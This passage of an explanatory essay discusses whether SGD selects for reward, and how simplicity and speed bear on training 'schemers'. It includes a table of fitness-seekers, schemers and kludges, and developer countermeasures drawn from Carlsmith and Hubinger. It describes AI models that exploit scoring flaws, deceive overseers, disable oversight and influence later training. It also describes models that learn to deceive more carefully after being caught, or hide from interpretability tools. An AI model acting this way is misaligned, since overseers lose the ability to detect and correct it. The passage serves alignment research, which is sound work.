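Researchers also disagree about how much a better score tells us. Some think that a lower loss for model A than for model B is a strong reason to expect training to produce A, even though SGD sometimes fails to find the best solution. Others think that "SGD selects for reward" leaves out too much, because training only responds to what a model does on the inputs it gets, and many goals could produce the same behaviour on those inputs. For example, a model with the goal of getting gold coins and a model with the goal of getting gold coins until 2040 will earn the same reward in every episode before then. If we expect the first goal because the second seems needlessly complicated, we are appealing to simplicity, which requires its own evidence.

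The two sides are partly talking about different comparisons. If SGD can reach two models, there is good reason to expect the one with the lower loss, but this doesn't help when their losses are equal. The two sides do disagree about agents that understand their own training. Such an agent might avoid trying a behaviour because it foresees that the reward would change its goals, and SGD would then never reinforce that behaviour. The opposing view is that an agent able to foresee the reward would normally pursue it.

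The behavioural selection model of Mallen and Shlegeris makes the problem of ties especially clear, because several very different motives do equally well in training:

| Motive | In training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker: wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake | takes the best-rewarded actions | looks for new ways to get what it wants, including unwelcome ones |
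| Schemer: wants long-term power for some other purpose | takes the best-rewarded actions | may disable oversight or influence the training of later models |
| Kludge: a bundle of narrower motives that fit the training tasks | takes the best-rewarded actions | probably keeps its habits, but is unlikely to be good at pursuing unfamiliar strategies |

All three models exploit any flaw in the scoring, so a developer who sees a model cheating on its tests can't tell from that alone whether it wants reward, wants power or has merely picked up a habit of cheating. On the contributors-to-reward reading, SGD favours all three equally. To say which is most likely, we have to know what the starting model was like and what SGD favours besides reward. Even that may not be enough to predict how a model behaves in use, because its motives could keep changing as it reflects on them or exchanges ideas with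 other systems.

### What should developers change?

If simplicity and speed matter only through reward, developers should try to make schemers earn less reward. Besides time pressure and limits on computation, Carlsmith suggests making models plan in writing that people can read, and setting more sophisticated traps that take more thought to tell from real opportunities. Training for longer, with less slack, would make a small disadvantage in reward matter more. If he is right that schemers lose more by being slower than they gain by being simpler, these measures only need to make speed matter somewhat.

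Hubinger also considers a softer form of this pressure, which favours short reasoning on each question separately, as a penalty on written reasoning might. He expects it to discourage deception on easy questions, where deception would be extra work, but not on hard ones that require a lot of complex reasoning anyway.

On the extra-criteria reading, developers can also influence the result by changing things that don't affect the score. They could choose a different architecture, optimiser or weight penalty, start from a different pretrained model, or teach the model what they want before giving it long tasks. Hubinger thinks developers need to do something like this. He bases this on the assumption that they have already trained the model on every kind of difficult example, and that schemers and well-intentioned models both handle these perfectly, so more examples can't separate the two kinds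 of model. He suggests using tools early in training to reveal what is happening inside the network, before there is a schemer that would try to hide from them.

Changing the architecture can make networks favour simpler or more complex functions, but a developer who wants to avoid schemers has to know which of these a schemer is. A stronger preference for simplicity makes scheming more likely if Hubinger is right, but less likely if the machinery for deception adds more complexity than a simple goal saves. Time pressure more clearly works against schemers, because everyone in this debate agrees that scheming takes at least some extra computation.

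### The cost of choosing wrongly

A developer might act on the contributors-to-reward reading when reward doesn't distinguish between the candidates. She sets traps, catches a model deceiving her and trains it not to. The model could become honest, or it could become more careful about when it deceives. Hubinger expects the second, because making a schemer slightly more cautious is a much smaller change than replacing its goal. Both changes earn full reward on the developer's tests, so she may feel safer than she is.

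A developer could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose he finds an architecture that makes schemers 1,000 times less likely at the start, and accepts some loss of capability to use it, but his scoring has a flaw that rewards deception. For a Bayesian learner, an advantage of 0.01 per example would cancel the factor of 1,000 after about 690 examples, so the learner would favour schemers for almost all of the training run.

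His mistake is probably easier to discover. The flaw has this effect only if the model earns extra reward during training by behaving differently, and he can search the training records for that behaviour. The first developer can't do this, because the model she should worry about behaved just like the one she wanted.
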